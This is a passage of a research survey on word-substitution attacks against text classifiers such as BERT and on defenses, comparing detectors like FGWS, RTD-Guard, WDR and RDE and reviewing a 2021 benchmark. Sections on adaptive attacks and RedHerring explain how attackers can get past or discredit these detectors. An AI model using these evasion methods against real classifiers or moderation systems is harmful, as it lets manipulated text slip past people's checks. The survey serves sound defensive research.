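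Their headline result is 90.7% "certified" accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, compared with 67.3% for the earlier method. This too is accuracy under the particle swarm attack. The new figures count only texts the model classified correctly before the attack, while the earlier ones apparently count all texts. Multiplying the new figures by clean accuracy makes the two roughly comparable. All figures below are percentages. A BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

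| Dataset and model | Earlier method, under attack | New method, as reported | New method, clean accuracy | New method, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 84.3 | 92.3 | 79.4 | 73.3 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.3 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 81.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 67.3 | 90.7 | 63.3 | 57.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 68.6 | 89.8 | 66.4 | 59.6 |

On this basis, the new method is worse in all four cases. By the same calculation, it is also worse under PWWS and the genetic attack, on both datasets and with both models.

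## Detecting altered inputs instead of resisting them

The defenses so far all try to make the classifier answer correctly even when an attacker has changed the words. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise altered text. The system can then discard the text, pass it to a human moderator, or undo the suspicious changes and classify the repaired version. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) argues that discarding is often enough. A company that analyses reviews to learn what its customers think gains nothing from an attacker's review, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

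Training and smoothing can make a classifier less accurate on clean texts, whereas a detector typically errs on them by raising false alarms, which delete legitimate posts or waste moderators' time. Most systems probably receive far more clean texts than altered ones, so false alarms can easily outnumber the attacks that the detector catches.

### Measuring a detector

A detector's true positive rate, t, is the share of adversarial texts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of clean texts that it flags. Most detectors score each text and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often set each one's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, usually 10%, and then compare true positive rates. The AUC, which covers all thresholds, is the probability that a random adversarial text scores higher than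 a random clean one.

Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision, which is the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial. If the test set has r clean texts for every adversarial one, then

precision = t / (t + r·f)

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + r·f)

Accuracy on a balanced set (r = 1) is (t + 1 − f)/2. F1 and precision depend heavily on r, as the table shows for an invented detector that flags 95% of adversarial texts and 10% of clean ones.

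| Clean texts per adversarial text | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| 9 | 51.4% | 66.7% |
| 99 | 8.8% | 16.0% |

Nearly all the published F1 scores come from balanced sets. If only one text in a hundred is adversarial, the same detector raises more than ten false alarms for every attack it catches.

### FGWS: replacing rare words with common ones

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) relies on attackers' tendency to replace words with rarer ones, which Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. When they ran PWWS against RoBERTa on IMDB, the average natural logarithm of a word's frequency in the training texts was 6.9 for the original words and 4.4 for the replacements, which corresponds to about 990 and 80 occurrences.

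FGWS tries to reverse such changes:

1. Find every word whose frequency in the training texts is below a threshold δ.
2. Collect each rare word's WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors. Substitute the most frequent candidate if it is more common than the rare word.
3. Classify both versions, and flag the text if the probability of the originally predicted label falls by more than a second threshold, γ.

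If X is the text as received, X′ the version with common words and y the label predicted for X, FGWS flags the text when

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of clean validation texts. Rusert (2025) set γ to 0.05 in *RedHerring Attack*, a study of how attackers can discredit detectors.

For example, the classifier gave the adversarial review from the first section, "The plot is thin but the troupe is terrific", a 0.44 probability of being positive and 0.56 of being negative. Suppose "troupe" is the only rare word and "cast" is its most common synonym. With "cast" restored, the probability of "positive" is 0.62, as it was during the attack, so "negative" falls by 0.18 to 0.38. That fall is well above 0.05, so FGWS flags the review. The table also includes two clean reviews, and their probabilities are invented too.

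| Review | Predicted label | Before | After | Fall | Decision at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered; "troupe" becomes "cast" | Negative | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 | Flag |
| Clean; "droll" becomes "funny" | Positive | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.02 | Pass |
| Clean; "elegiac" becomes "sad" | Positive | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.08 | Flag (false alarm) |

FGWS flags the last review even though its predicted label never changes. Raising γ to 0.10 would prevent this and still catch the altered review, but FGWS would then miss attacks where confidence falls by less than that.

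Mozes and colleagues tested FGWS on 2,000 IMDB reviews and reported F1 scores of up to 91.4% with RoBERTa. The highest score was against a simple baseline attack that replaces randomly chosen words with their most damaging WordNet synonyms. They had also used this attack to tune δ. Against PWWS, F1 was 82.3% on IMDB and 74.2% on SST-2, with false-alarm rates of 9.3% and 11.4%. When they tuned FGWS for false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, it caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of adversarial texts on IMDB, depending on the rate and the attack, and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2.

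FGWS can also repair texts. Classifying the version with common words raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB texts altered by PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%. Doing the same with clean texts lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

### RTD-Guard: finding words that don't fit

FGWS ignores the rest of the sentence, so it can't detect a common word in the wrong place. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such words with the language model ELECTRA, which was trained to tell original tokens in a sentence from replacements made by another network. Word-substitution attacks also replace tokens, so *RTD-Guard* uses ELECTRA without further training.

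ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens and runs the classifier on the original and masked texts. If c is the label predicted for the original text x, and x_m is the masked version, the detection score is

S = ( f(x)_c − f(x_m)_c )²

The default threshold is 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the probability of the predicted label.

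In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the predicted topic changed from science and technology to world news, with a probability of 0.54. After RTD-Guard masked most of the altered phrase, the classifier again predicted science and technology, with a probability of 0.96. The probability of world news was then at most 0.04, so S was at least 0.25, well over the threshold.

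RTD-Guard runs the classifier only twice per text. It processed 2,444 AG News texts in 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for classification alone and 78.3 seconds for FGWS.

### WDR: removing one word at a time

An adversarial text usually fools the classifier through a few carefully chosen words, so its predicted label may change if one of them disappears. Word-level differential reaction (WDR), which Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, introduced, measures this for every word. It replaces the word x_i with an "unknown" marker and computes

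WDR(x_i) = f(x∖x_i)_(y*) − max_(y≠y*) f(x∖x_i)_y

Here f gives logits rather than probabilities, x∖x_i is the text without the word x_i, and y* is the label predicted for the full text. The result is the margin by which y* still leads without the word. A negative value means removing the word changes the prediction.

In an example from Mosca and colleagues, an attack made the classifier label a negative film review as positive by replacing "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly". The table shows the margins before and after the attack.

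| Original review (predicted negative) | Margin | Altered review (predicted positive) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6.89 | Nothing removed | 4.02 |
| "worst" removed | 3.43 | "tough" removed | −3.64 |
| "sick" removed | 6.76 | "silly" removed | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" removed | 6.86 | "absolutely" removed | 0.79 |

Even "worst" is not essential to the original prediction, whereas removing either of the attacker's words restores the correct label.

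WDR sorts the values for the whole text and passes the list to a second classifier, rather than simply flagging every text with a negative value. This classifier has learned from examples to distinguish clean from adversarial texts. Mosca and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They trained one version on 3,000 IMDB texts and another on 2,400 AG News texts. PWWS had altered half of each set to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

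They then tested both versions on 28 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, mostly without retraining. WDR had a higher F1 than FGWS in 22 of these, and its average lead over all 28 was about nine points. The five in which it did worse all used the PWWS attack. FGWS may have an advantage there because it and PWWS both look for synonyms in WordNet, so FGWS can often recover the original word.

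WDR is less reliable on short texts. On Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of brief film reviews, its F1 was between 68.5% and 75.8%. A short clean review may depend on a single word, which makes it resemble an adversarial one. WDR is also slow because it runs the classifier once for each word. In the timing test by Zhu and colleagues, it took 384.1 seconds, nearly eleven times as long as RTD-Guard.

### Randomized substitution and vote

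In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) make 25 copies of a text and replace a random 60% of the words in each with synonyms, or 80% for the longer IMDB reviews. They leave the most frequent words in the training texts unchanged. They then add up the copies' logits and flag the text if the class with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the text as received. If the text is flagged, that class replaces the original label.

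The procedure resembles randomized smoothing, but it compares the combined answer with the original one instead of using it to prove robustness. Wang and colleagues reason that an attacker's replacements work together, so random changes are likely to disrupt them. A clean text usually contains enough evidence for its label to stay the same after random changes.

In tests on IMDB, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 9.5%. Repairing the texts by randomized substitution raised accuracy to 89.1%, compared with 83.0% for FGWS. Accuracy on clean reviews was 92.1% with the detector, practically the same as without it. The adversarial texts were made to fool the undefended classifier.

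### UAPAD: one perturbation for every text

UAPAD tests a prediction by shifting the word embeddings. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) bases this test on the idea that an adversarial text tends to lie close to the boundary between two classes, because the attacker wants to change the original text as little as possible. A small shift should therefore change an adversarial text's label more easily than a clean text's.

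The push is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single shift δ that changes the classifier's answer for most inputs. Finding it doesn't require the original training data. Gao and colleagues took texts from an unrelated dataset, adjusted their embeddings until the classifier was more than 85% confident about each, and then used gradient ascent to find one shift of fixed length that raised the loss for all of them. To check a new text x, UAPAD compares

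f(x) and f(x + wδ)

and flags the text if the predicted labels differ. The weight w, set to 0.5, makes the push weak enough to leave most clean texts alone.

The paper doesn't fully explain how this works with two classes. A shift that pushes every text towards "negative" can't change the label of an adversarial text already classified as negative. A working detector presumably needs a separate shift for each label.

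UAPAD was most accurate on AG News, reaching 95.8% against TextFooler, compared with 83.7% on SST-2 and 84.1% on IMDB. Checking 1,500 SST-2 texts took 3.58 seconds, barely longer than the 3.42 seconds for classification alone, because the two versions of each text can run in parallel.

### What the 2022 benchmark changed

Earlier papers on detectors used different attacks and different mixtures of clean and adversarial texts. Yoo and colleagues created a fixed set of adversarial texts so that every detector could be tested on the same ones. The set covers four datasets, four classifiers and four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj. BAE uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the sentence, and TF-adj is TextFooler with a much stricter similarity threshold. Their main tests compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

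They also proposed a detector of their own, robust density estimation (RDE), which needs only clean training texts and access to the classifier's internal vectors. It takes the vector z that BERT computes for a text just before the output layer, and reduces it from 768 numbers to 100. For each class k, RDE then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the vectors of the training texts:

p(z | k) ∝ exp( −½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k) )

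The centre μ_k and spread Σ_k come from the most tightly clustered texts, so a few outliers can't distort them. RDE flags a new text if its vector is improbable for the class the classifier predicts.

The table shows the percentage of adversarial texts that each detector caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, with BERT as the classifier. The IMDB and AG News figures come from Zhu and colleagues, who reran the benchmark with newer detectors. The SST-2 figures come from the original benchmark.

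| Dataset and attack | FGWS | RDE | WDR | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 84.6 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 88.2 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 98.1 |
| IMDB, BAE | 62.1 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 98.0 |
| IMDB, TF-adj | 72.6 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 96.3 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 82.4 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| AG News, PWWS | 91.0 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| AG News, BAE | 65.0 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 98.1 |
| AG News, TF-adj | 64.1 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 100 |
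| SST-2, TextFooler | 60.8 | 66.1 | – | – |
| SST-2, PWWS | 79.9 | 54.3 | – | – |
| SST-2, BAE | 34.7 | 48.0 | – | – |

FGWS did much worse against BAE and TF-adj, two attacks that Mozes and colleagues had not tested. Yoo and colleagues attribute the weaker results to its reliance on rare words. FGWS had looked strong partly because its original tests used attacks that often choose rare words as substitutes.

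SST-2 was difficult for both detectors, probably because its texts are short, with a median of 16 words. Zhu and colleagues did not test on SST-2, so RTD-Guard's near-perfect results apply only to longer texts. Masking five tokens would remove almost a third of a typical SST-2 sentence, which could easily cause false alarms.

The high detection rates for TF-adj matter less because the attack produced few adversarial texts to detect. It fooled BERT on only 11% of the IMDB texts and 5% of the AG News texts it attempted. F1 also depends heavily on the ratio of clean to adversarial texts. In a second IMDB test, with roughly nine clean texts for each successful TF-adj attack, RDE still caught 98.8% of the adversarial texts, but its F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7%.

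Failed attacks, in which the classifier still labels the altered text correctly, make detection even harder. Most tests exclude these texts, although a real system would receive them too. When Gao and colleagues included them, UAPAD's accuracy against TextFooler on AG News fell from 95.8% to 88.6%. Missing a failed attack matters if the aim is to exclude manipulated reviews from a survey of opinion, even though it causes no classification error.

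Rusert retested three of the detectors on balanced sets of clean texts and texts altered by PWWS, where guessing would score 50%. Across several classifiers, WDR was 92.3% to 94.0% accurate on AG News but only 55.5% to 77.1% accurate on Rotten Tomatoes. FGWS scored at least 81.8% in every case except DistilBERT on SST-2, where it scored 63.0%. UAPAD ranged from 69.4% to 94.1%. The ranking of detectors depends on the attack and the length of the texts. No common ranking includes both detectors and other defenses, because the 2021 comparison left detectors out.

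### Attackers who know about the detector

The results so far come from attackers who tried only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both. Yoo and colleagues note that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that, for images, partial knowledge of a detector was enough to defeat it.

FGWS never changes common words, so it can miss attacks that use them. Suppose the attacker had replaced "cast" with "company", a word that appears thousands of times in film reviews, and the label had flipped. FGWS would leave the text unchanged, so the probability would not fall and FGWS would not flag the text.

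Mozes and colleagues tried restricting attacks to replacements as common as the original words. They report that this made the attacks considerably weaker because there were fewer candidates, but they give no figures and leave the question for later work. A real attacker doesn't have to follow such a strict rule and could use a rare word as long as its most common synonym also fools the classifier.

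Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by letting five attacks query the classifier and detector as a single system, so that the search would favour texts that got past both. The table shows the system's percentage accuracy on AG News with a convolutional network as the classifier. An "unaware" attacker prepares the texts using only the classifier. The label-only attack is Maheshwary and colleagues' decision-based attack.

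| Attack | No detector | FGWS, unaware | FGWS, informed | Random substitution, unaware | Random substitution, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| Particle swarm | 36.4 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 24.8 or 34.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Label-only | 41.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

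(The paper gives two different figures for TextFooler without a detector.)

Most of FGWS's benefit disappeared once the attacker could query it. Under four of the five attacks, the classifier with FGWS was only five to nine points more accurate than the classifier alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks succeeded by choosing common words.

Randomized substitution held up much better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its randomness. Each query gives a slightly different answer, so an attacker using an ordinary search can't easily tell whether a replacement helped. The attacker could submit the same text several times and average the answers, as Tramèr and colleagues did against a defense for images. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so their result is encouraging but not conclusive.

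Yoo and colleagues adapted the attacks to RDE. An ordinary attack stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the text's vector between the two classes, where clean texts are rare. Their version continues until the classifier is at least 90% confident in the wrong label. On IMDB, this reduced RDE's AUC by about three points with BERT and five to six with RoBERTa, but the AUC stayed at 92% or higher.

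The same change slightly improved FGWS, because the attack had to replace more words. Its AUC against the stronger version of PWWS on RoBERTa was 95.3%, above RDE's 92.0%. An attack that evades one detector can therefore be easier for another to catch. Raising the confidence to 99% did get texts past RDE, but they contained more grammatical errors and were less similar to the originals. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model could optimise directly against RDE's score.

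There is less evidence for the other detectors. Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks on WDR to future work, but suggested that attackers might avoid relying on a few words. Suppose eight replacements each move the margin one point towards the wrong label, which then leads by two points. If any one replacement is removed, the wrong label still leads by one point, so WDR finds no negative values, even though the eight replacements together reversed the prediction.

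UAPAD may be vulnerable to the same high-confidence attacks as RDE, because it relies on adversarial texts lying close to a boundary. In RTD-Guard's published tests, the attacker queries only the classifier. But anyone can download ELECTRA, so an attacker could use it to choose replacements that it rates as natural. Changing more than five words might also help the attacker, since RTD-Guard would have to leave some of them unmasked.

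### RedHerring: provoking false alarms

An attacker may also want to discredit a detector. Rusert imagines a website where an automated classifier checks posts and a detector sends suspicious ones to human moderators. If the detector keeps flagging posts that the classifier has labeled correctly, the moderators may stop trusting it, or the website may switch it off.

RedHerring inserts words into a post so that the detector flags it but the classifier still labels it correctly. It finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, uses BERT to suggest a new word to insert beside each, and searches for an insertion that has both effects. The attacker needs to see the scores of both systems to do this.

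Rusert tested the attack on AG News, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, with three classifiers for each dataset. Detector accuracy fell by an average of about 39 points for WDR, 62 for FGWS and 39 for UAPAD, while the classifiers' average accuracy rose by three to eight points. All the test texts started out clean, and Rusert counted any alarm on the altered versions as false. The drops therefore measure how many false alarms an attacker can provoke, not whether the detectors missed more real attacks.

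Calling these alarms false is debatable, because someone did alter the texts. They are false only if the detector is meant to warn that the classifier may be wrong, rather than to recognise any manipulation.

Rusert also showed three people the classifier's label and the detector's verdict for each text, then asked them to judge whether the text had been attacked. Their majority vote agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of those altered by PWWS, but on only 41% of the RedHerring texts. This supports the idea that RedHerring undermines trust, although there were only 40 texts of each kind and the annotators often disagreed.

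Training WDR on RedHerring texts helped little. On Rotten Tomatoes, it raised accuracy against new RedHerring texts by five to nine points, to at most 16.4%.

Rusert's simpler remedy treats high classifier confidence as a reason not to flag a text. Attacks such as PWWS usually leave the classifier with low confidence in its wrong answer, whereas RedHerring leaves it with high confidence in the right one. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9, FGWS raised far fewer false alarms on RedHerring texts from AG News, and its average accuracy on them rose from 34.9% to 82.6%. However, it missed more real attacks, and its accuracy on texts altered by PWWS fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

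Attackers could also target the confidence check. The stronger attacks that Yoo and colleagues ran against RDE already continue until the classifier is 90% confident in the wrong label. FGWS detected the resulting texts well, but a confidence check could override those detections.

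## The 2021 comparison under common attack settings

Each team had chosen its own attacks, so the published scores of the defenses described so far could not be used to rank them. In 2021, Li and colleagues tested eleven defenses against the same three attacks: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. They applied each defense to BERT on two tasks, classifying AG News articles by topic and IMDB reviews as positive or negative.

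Nine of the eleven are PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT, InfoBERT, DNE, ASCC, SAFER, RanMASK and FreeLB++. The other two add altered texts to the training data. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own version of FreeLB, with more ascent steps and no norm limit. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and say they measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen texts.

### Four limits on the attacker

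The same limits applied to all three attacks. The table converts them for a text of average length.

| Limit | AG News (44 words) | IMDB (208 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity to the original | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Words the attack may change | 30%, or about 13 | 10%, or about 21 |
| Queries to the model | 50 × length, or about 2,200 | 50 × length, or about 10,400 |

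Li and colleagues set two of these limits by experiment. They attacked undefended BERT with five greedy attacks: the three above, PWWS, and DeepWordBug, which only makes typing errors. On AG News, they let the attacks change 30% of the words and raised the number of candidates per word from 10 to 70. Accuracy kept falling as the number rose, but very little beyond 50. They set the limit at 50 because a longer list contains more words that aren't really synonyms. They chose the share of changeable words in the same way, trying 10% to 50% on AG News and 2% to 14% on IMDB.

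The query limit follows from how a greedy attack works. The attack tries up to 50 candidates for each word and replaces each word at most once, so a text of L words needs at most 50 × L queries for the candidates, plus about L to rank the words. This total is almost exactly the limit, so the limit can seldom have stopped a greedy attack. The highest average number of queries was 662 on AG News, for BERT-Attack against RanMASK, and 2,372 on IMDB, for TextBugger against SAFER.

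### Why the genetic and swarm searches are missing

The same limit is much tighter for searches that evolve a population of texts. Li and colleagues tried the genetic attack and particle swarm optimization in preliminary tests, then dropped them because they were slow and performed poorly within the limit. Yoo and colleagues had already found that both searches lagged behind greedy ones when they restricted the number of queries, on long Yelp reviews and on short film reviews.

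Li and colleagues also argue that unrestricted searches are unfair to defenders, because almost no model stays accurate against an attacker who can send it huge numbers of queries. This seems a better reason to report such results separately than to leave them out. A website can limit how often a user submits text, but an attacker with a copy of the model has no such limit.

Slower searches find adversarial texts that greedy ones miss, so leaving out the slower searches probably makes every defense look stronger. For example, TextFooler succeeded on 46% of the AG News texts it attempted against FreeLB++, and a slower search might well have succeeded on some of the others.

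The number of queries required is also a weaker objection now than it was in 2021. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* describes a genetic attack that used an average of 204 queries per text on AG News, less than a tenth of the 2021 limit. The attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 91.6% to 56.9%. BAE reduced the same network's accuracy to 73.9% with 114 queries, and A2T, another word-substitution attack, reduced it to 82.2% with 27. The genetic attack changed 13.1% of words, compared with 6.7% for BAE, but this is well within the 30% limit. The network had no defense, so the result doesn't show how well FreeLB++ or RanMASK would have resisted the attack.

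Researchers who propose new defenses still use the search methods that the 2021 comparison left out. In 2026, Bouri and colleagues tested their defense with the genetic attack, PWWS and particle swarm optimization, but with none of the three attacks used in the comparison.

### Which altered texts should count

A comparison of defenses has to set quality requirements for the attacks, because an attack can otherwise succeed by changing what a text means. Morris and colleagues found that people rated the genetic attack's texts even lower than TextFooler's for preserving meaning (2.70 and 3.28 on the five-point scale). A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. To raise the ratings to about 4, Morris and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement and 0.98 between the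 two texts, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The word-level threshold reduced TextFooler's success rate the most. On IMDB, the rate was 13.9% with all the constraints, 45.0% without the text-level threshold and 87.1% without the word-level one.

The 2021 limits include a text-level threshold but no common word-level one. Their 0.84 isn't directly comparable with the 0.98 above, because the two come from different sentence encoders. It does, however, match TextFooler's own default, which has an odd history. According to the source code of TextAttack, the library that Li and colleagues used, TextFooler's programmers meant to compute similarity from the angle θ between two sentence vectors as

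similarity = 1 − θ/π

They required a similarity of at least 0.5 but forgot to divide the angle by π. Their program accepted a text only if 1 − θ was at least 0.5, which limits the angle to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The correct formula, 1 − θ/π, gives a similarity of 0.84 at that angle. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees.

Li and colleagues describe their 0.84 as a cosine, which would permit a slightly wider angle of 33 degrees. Either way, the threshold is no stricter than the one TextFooler already used when people rated its texts 3.28. The limit of 50 candidates is also TextFooler's default, so the main new restriction on TextFooler was the limit on changed words.

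The common settings in the 2021 comparison allowed 50 word candidates, while TextBugger's inventors, Li and colleagues (a different team), gave it five in 2018. BERT-Attack originally used 48, so the limit made little difference to it. Anyone who repeats the comparison today should check this setting, because TextAttack now gives BERT-Attack only eight candidates by default to save time.

Many of the successful attacks in the 2021 comparison probably changed the meaning of the text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) identifies one cause, which is that attacks using WordNet ignore a word's sense in context. Such texts may distort the ranking as well as lower every score. If an attack changes "riveting" to "baffling", the comparison rewards a model that still classifies the review as favourable and penalises one that responds to the change in meaning.

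### Data augmentation, a baseline that knows the attack

Adversarial data augmentation is the simplest defense in the comparison. The defender attacks the training texts, adds the successful adversarial versions with their correct labels, and trains the model on the larger set.

MixADA, which Chenglei Si and colleagues proposed in 2020, also trains on blends of examples. A blend might combine 70% of a sports item's internal vector with 30% of a business item's, and the model would learn to predict "70% sports, 30% business". The blends are meant to cover more of the possible inputs than a limited number of adversarial texts can.

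These two baselines have an advantage over the other defenses because, as Li and colleagues point out, the defender has to know the attacker's algorithm in advance to produce the training examples. The scores for augmentation therefore show roughly what a defender could gain by anticipating the attack.

Earlier evidence had cast doubt on whether augmentation works. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on 9,595 training texts from MR, the collection of single-sentence film reviews, and added the 7,382 adversarial texts it found to the training data. They trained five BERT models from different random starting points and found no significant change in robustness. Their stricter version of TextFooler produced only 825 texts, which made no significant difference either. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit, but Jin and colleagues had reported one. Robustness varied considerably between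 training runs, so Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin's team may have trained one model of each kind and been lucky.

### The results

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Defense | AG News clean | AG News TextFooler | AG News TextBugger | AG News BERT-Attack | IMDB clean | IMDB TextFooler | IMDB TextBugger | IMDB BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
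| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
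| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

Every defense scored higher than undefended BERT under every attack, but all the defended models remained highly vulnerable. The best score in the table is 55.9%, for FreeLB++ under TextBugger on AG News, where the attack still changed 41% of the correct predictions it targeted.

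Some defenses did well on only one of the datasets. Data augmentation was second to FreeLB++ under TextFooler on AG News. On IMDB, it tied for last with MixADA under TextFooler and was barely better than no defense under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues suggest that longer texts are harder to defend because they give the attacker more combinations to search. This would hurt augmentation in particular, since the adversarial texts in its training data would cover a smaller share of those combinations.

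SAFER did much better on IMDB than its AG News scores suggest. Li and colleagues attribute the robustness of SAFER and RanMASK to averaging over many copies of each text. They averaged the logits of 100 copies on AG News but only 16 on IMDB, presumably to save time. Averages over 16 copies vary more from one query to the next, which may have misled the greedy attacks, but the comparison doesn't test this.

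The scores are far below those in several of the original papers. On AG News, DNE scored 28.7% with BERT under TextFooler, compared with about 90% originally with an LSTM under the PWWS and genetic attacks. On IMDB, ASCC with BERT scored 19.4% under TextFooler, compared with 70.2% originally under the genetic attack. RanMASK's result on AG News was closer to the original, at 37.9% under TextFooler compared with 42.7% in Zeng and colleagues' test with averaged logits.

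Results obtained under common settings in one study may not hold in another. Bouri and Saoud found that SAFER scored 9.5% under TextFooler on IMDB, 30 points below the 2021 figure, although undefended BERT scored 10.3% in both studies. They used 500 test texts and the attack's default settings, which do not include the 2021 comparison's 10% limit on changed words. That limit would help a defended model more than an undefended one if the attacker had to change more words to fool the defended model. The two teams may also have set up SAFER differently.

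### Separate synonym lists

In their original tests, DNE, ASCC and SAFER mostly had access to the attacker's synonym list. Li and colleagues prevented this by building the attackers' lists from counter-fitted vectors and the defenders' lists from ordinary GloVe vectors.

To measure the effect of this rule, they repeated the AG News test and gave the defenders the attacker's list. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler in per cent. Undefended BERT scored 19.1%.

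| Defense | With the attacker's list | With a separate list | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 54% |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 63% |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 54% |

The last column compares the loss with the defense's original gain over undefended BERT. For example, SAFER gained 27.5 points with the attacker's list and 12.7 without it. More than half of each defense's gain depended on having the attacker's list. Under TextBugger, SAFER and DNE each lost about 14 points with separate lists, and ASCC lost about seven.

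One pair of figures for DNE looks wrong. An accuracy under attack of 44.9% and a success rate of 54.0% would require a clean accuracy of 97.6%, but the paper reports 93.4%. If the success rate and the clean accuracy are right, DNE scored about 43% with the attacker's list, and its loss was closer to 14 points than 16.

Access to the attacker's list does not explain the whole gap between these scores and the original ones, since DNE stayed far below 90% even with that list. The different model and attacks may explain some of the rest. The 2021 comparison also allowed 50 candidates per word, which probably gave the attacker far more choice than Alzantot's lists.

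The separate lists also overlapped heavily. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers', and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. Both sets of vectors put many of the same words close together, so the test is easier for the defenses than one where the attacker uses an unrelated thesaurus.

The 73% figure can also mislead readers about how well the defender was prepared. It measures how many of the defender's synonyms the attacker also had, but a defense depends on how many of the attacker's synonyms the defender had. Suppose the defender lists ten synonyms for "film", the attacker lists 50, and seven are on both lists. The attacker then has 70% of the defender's synonyms, but the defender has only 14% of the attacker's.

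Li and colleagues recommend that future studies assume the defender cannot see the attacker's list. A real defender could use counter-fitted vectors, which are public, but an attacker could then switch to another source, and the defender would have to retrain the model or rebuild its tables. Using separate lists for the attacker and defender is a simple way to include that disadvantage in the test.

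### How firm the ranking is

FreeLB++ has the highest score in five of the six attack columns. On AG News, it leads the next-best defense by 12.9 points under TextFooler and 10.9 under TextBugger. These gaps are too large to be due to chance in which texts the researchers sampled.

Under BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK ranks first of the eleven defenses with 49.5%, and FreeLB++ ranks seventh with 41.8%. This may be because BERT-Attack's replacements need not be near-synonyms, and RanMASK hides words regardless of what they are. On IMDB, RanMASK also did far better under BERT-Attack than under the other two attacks.

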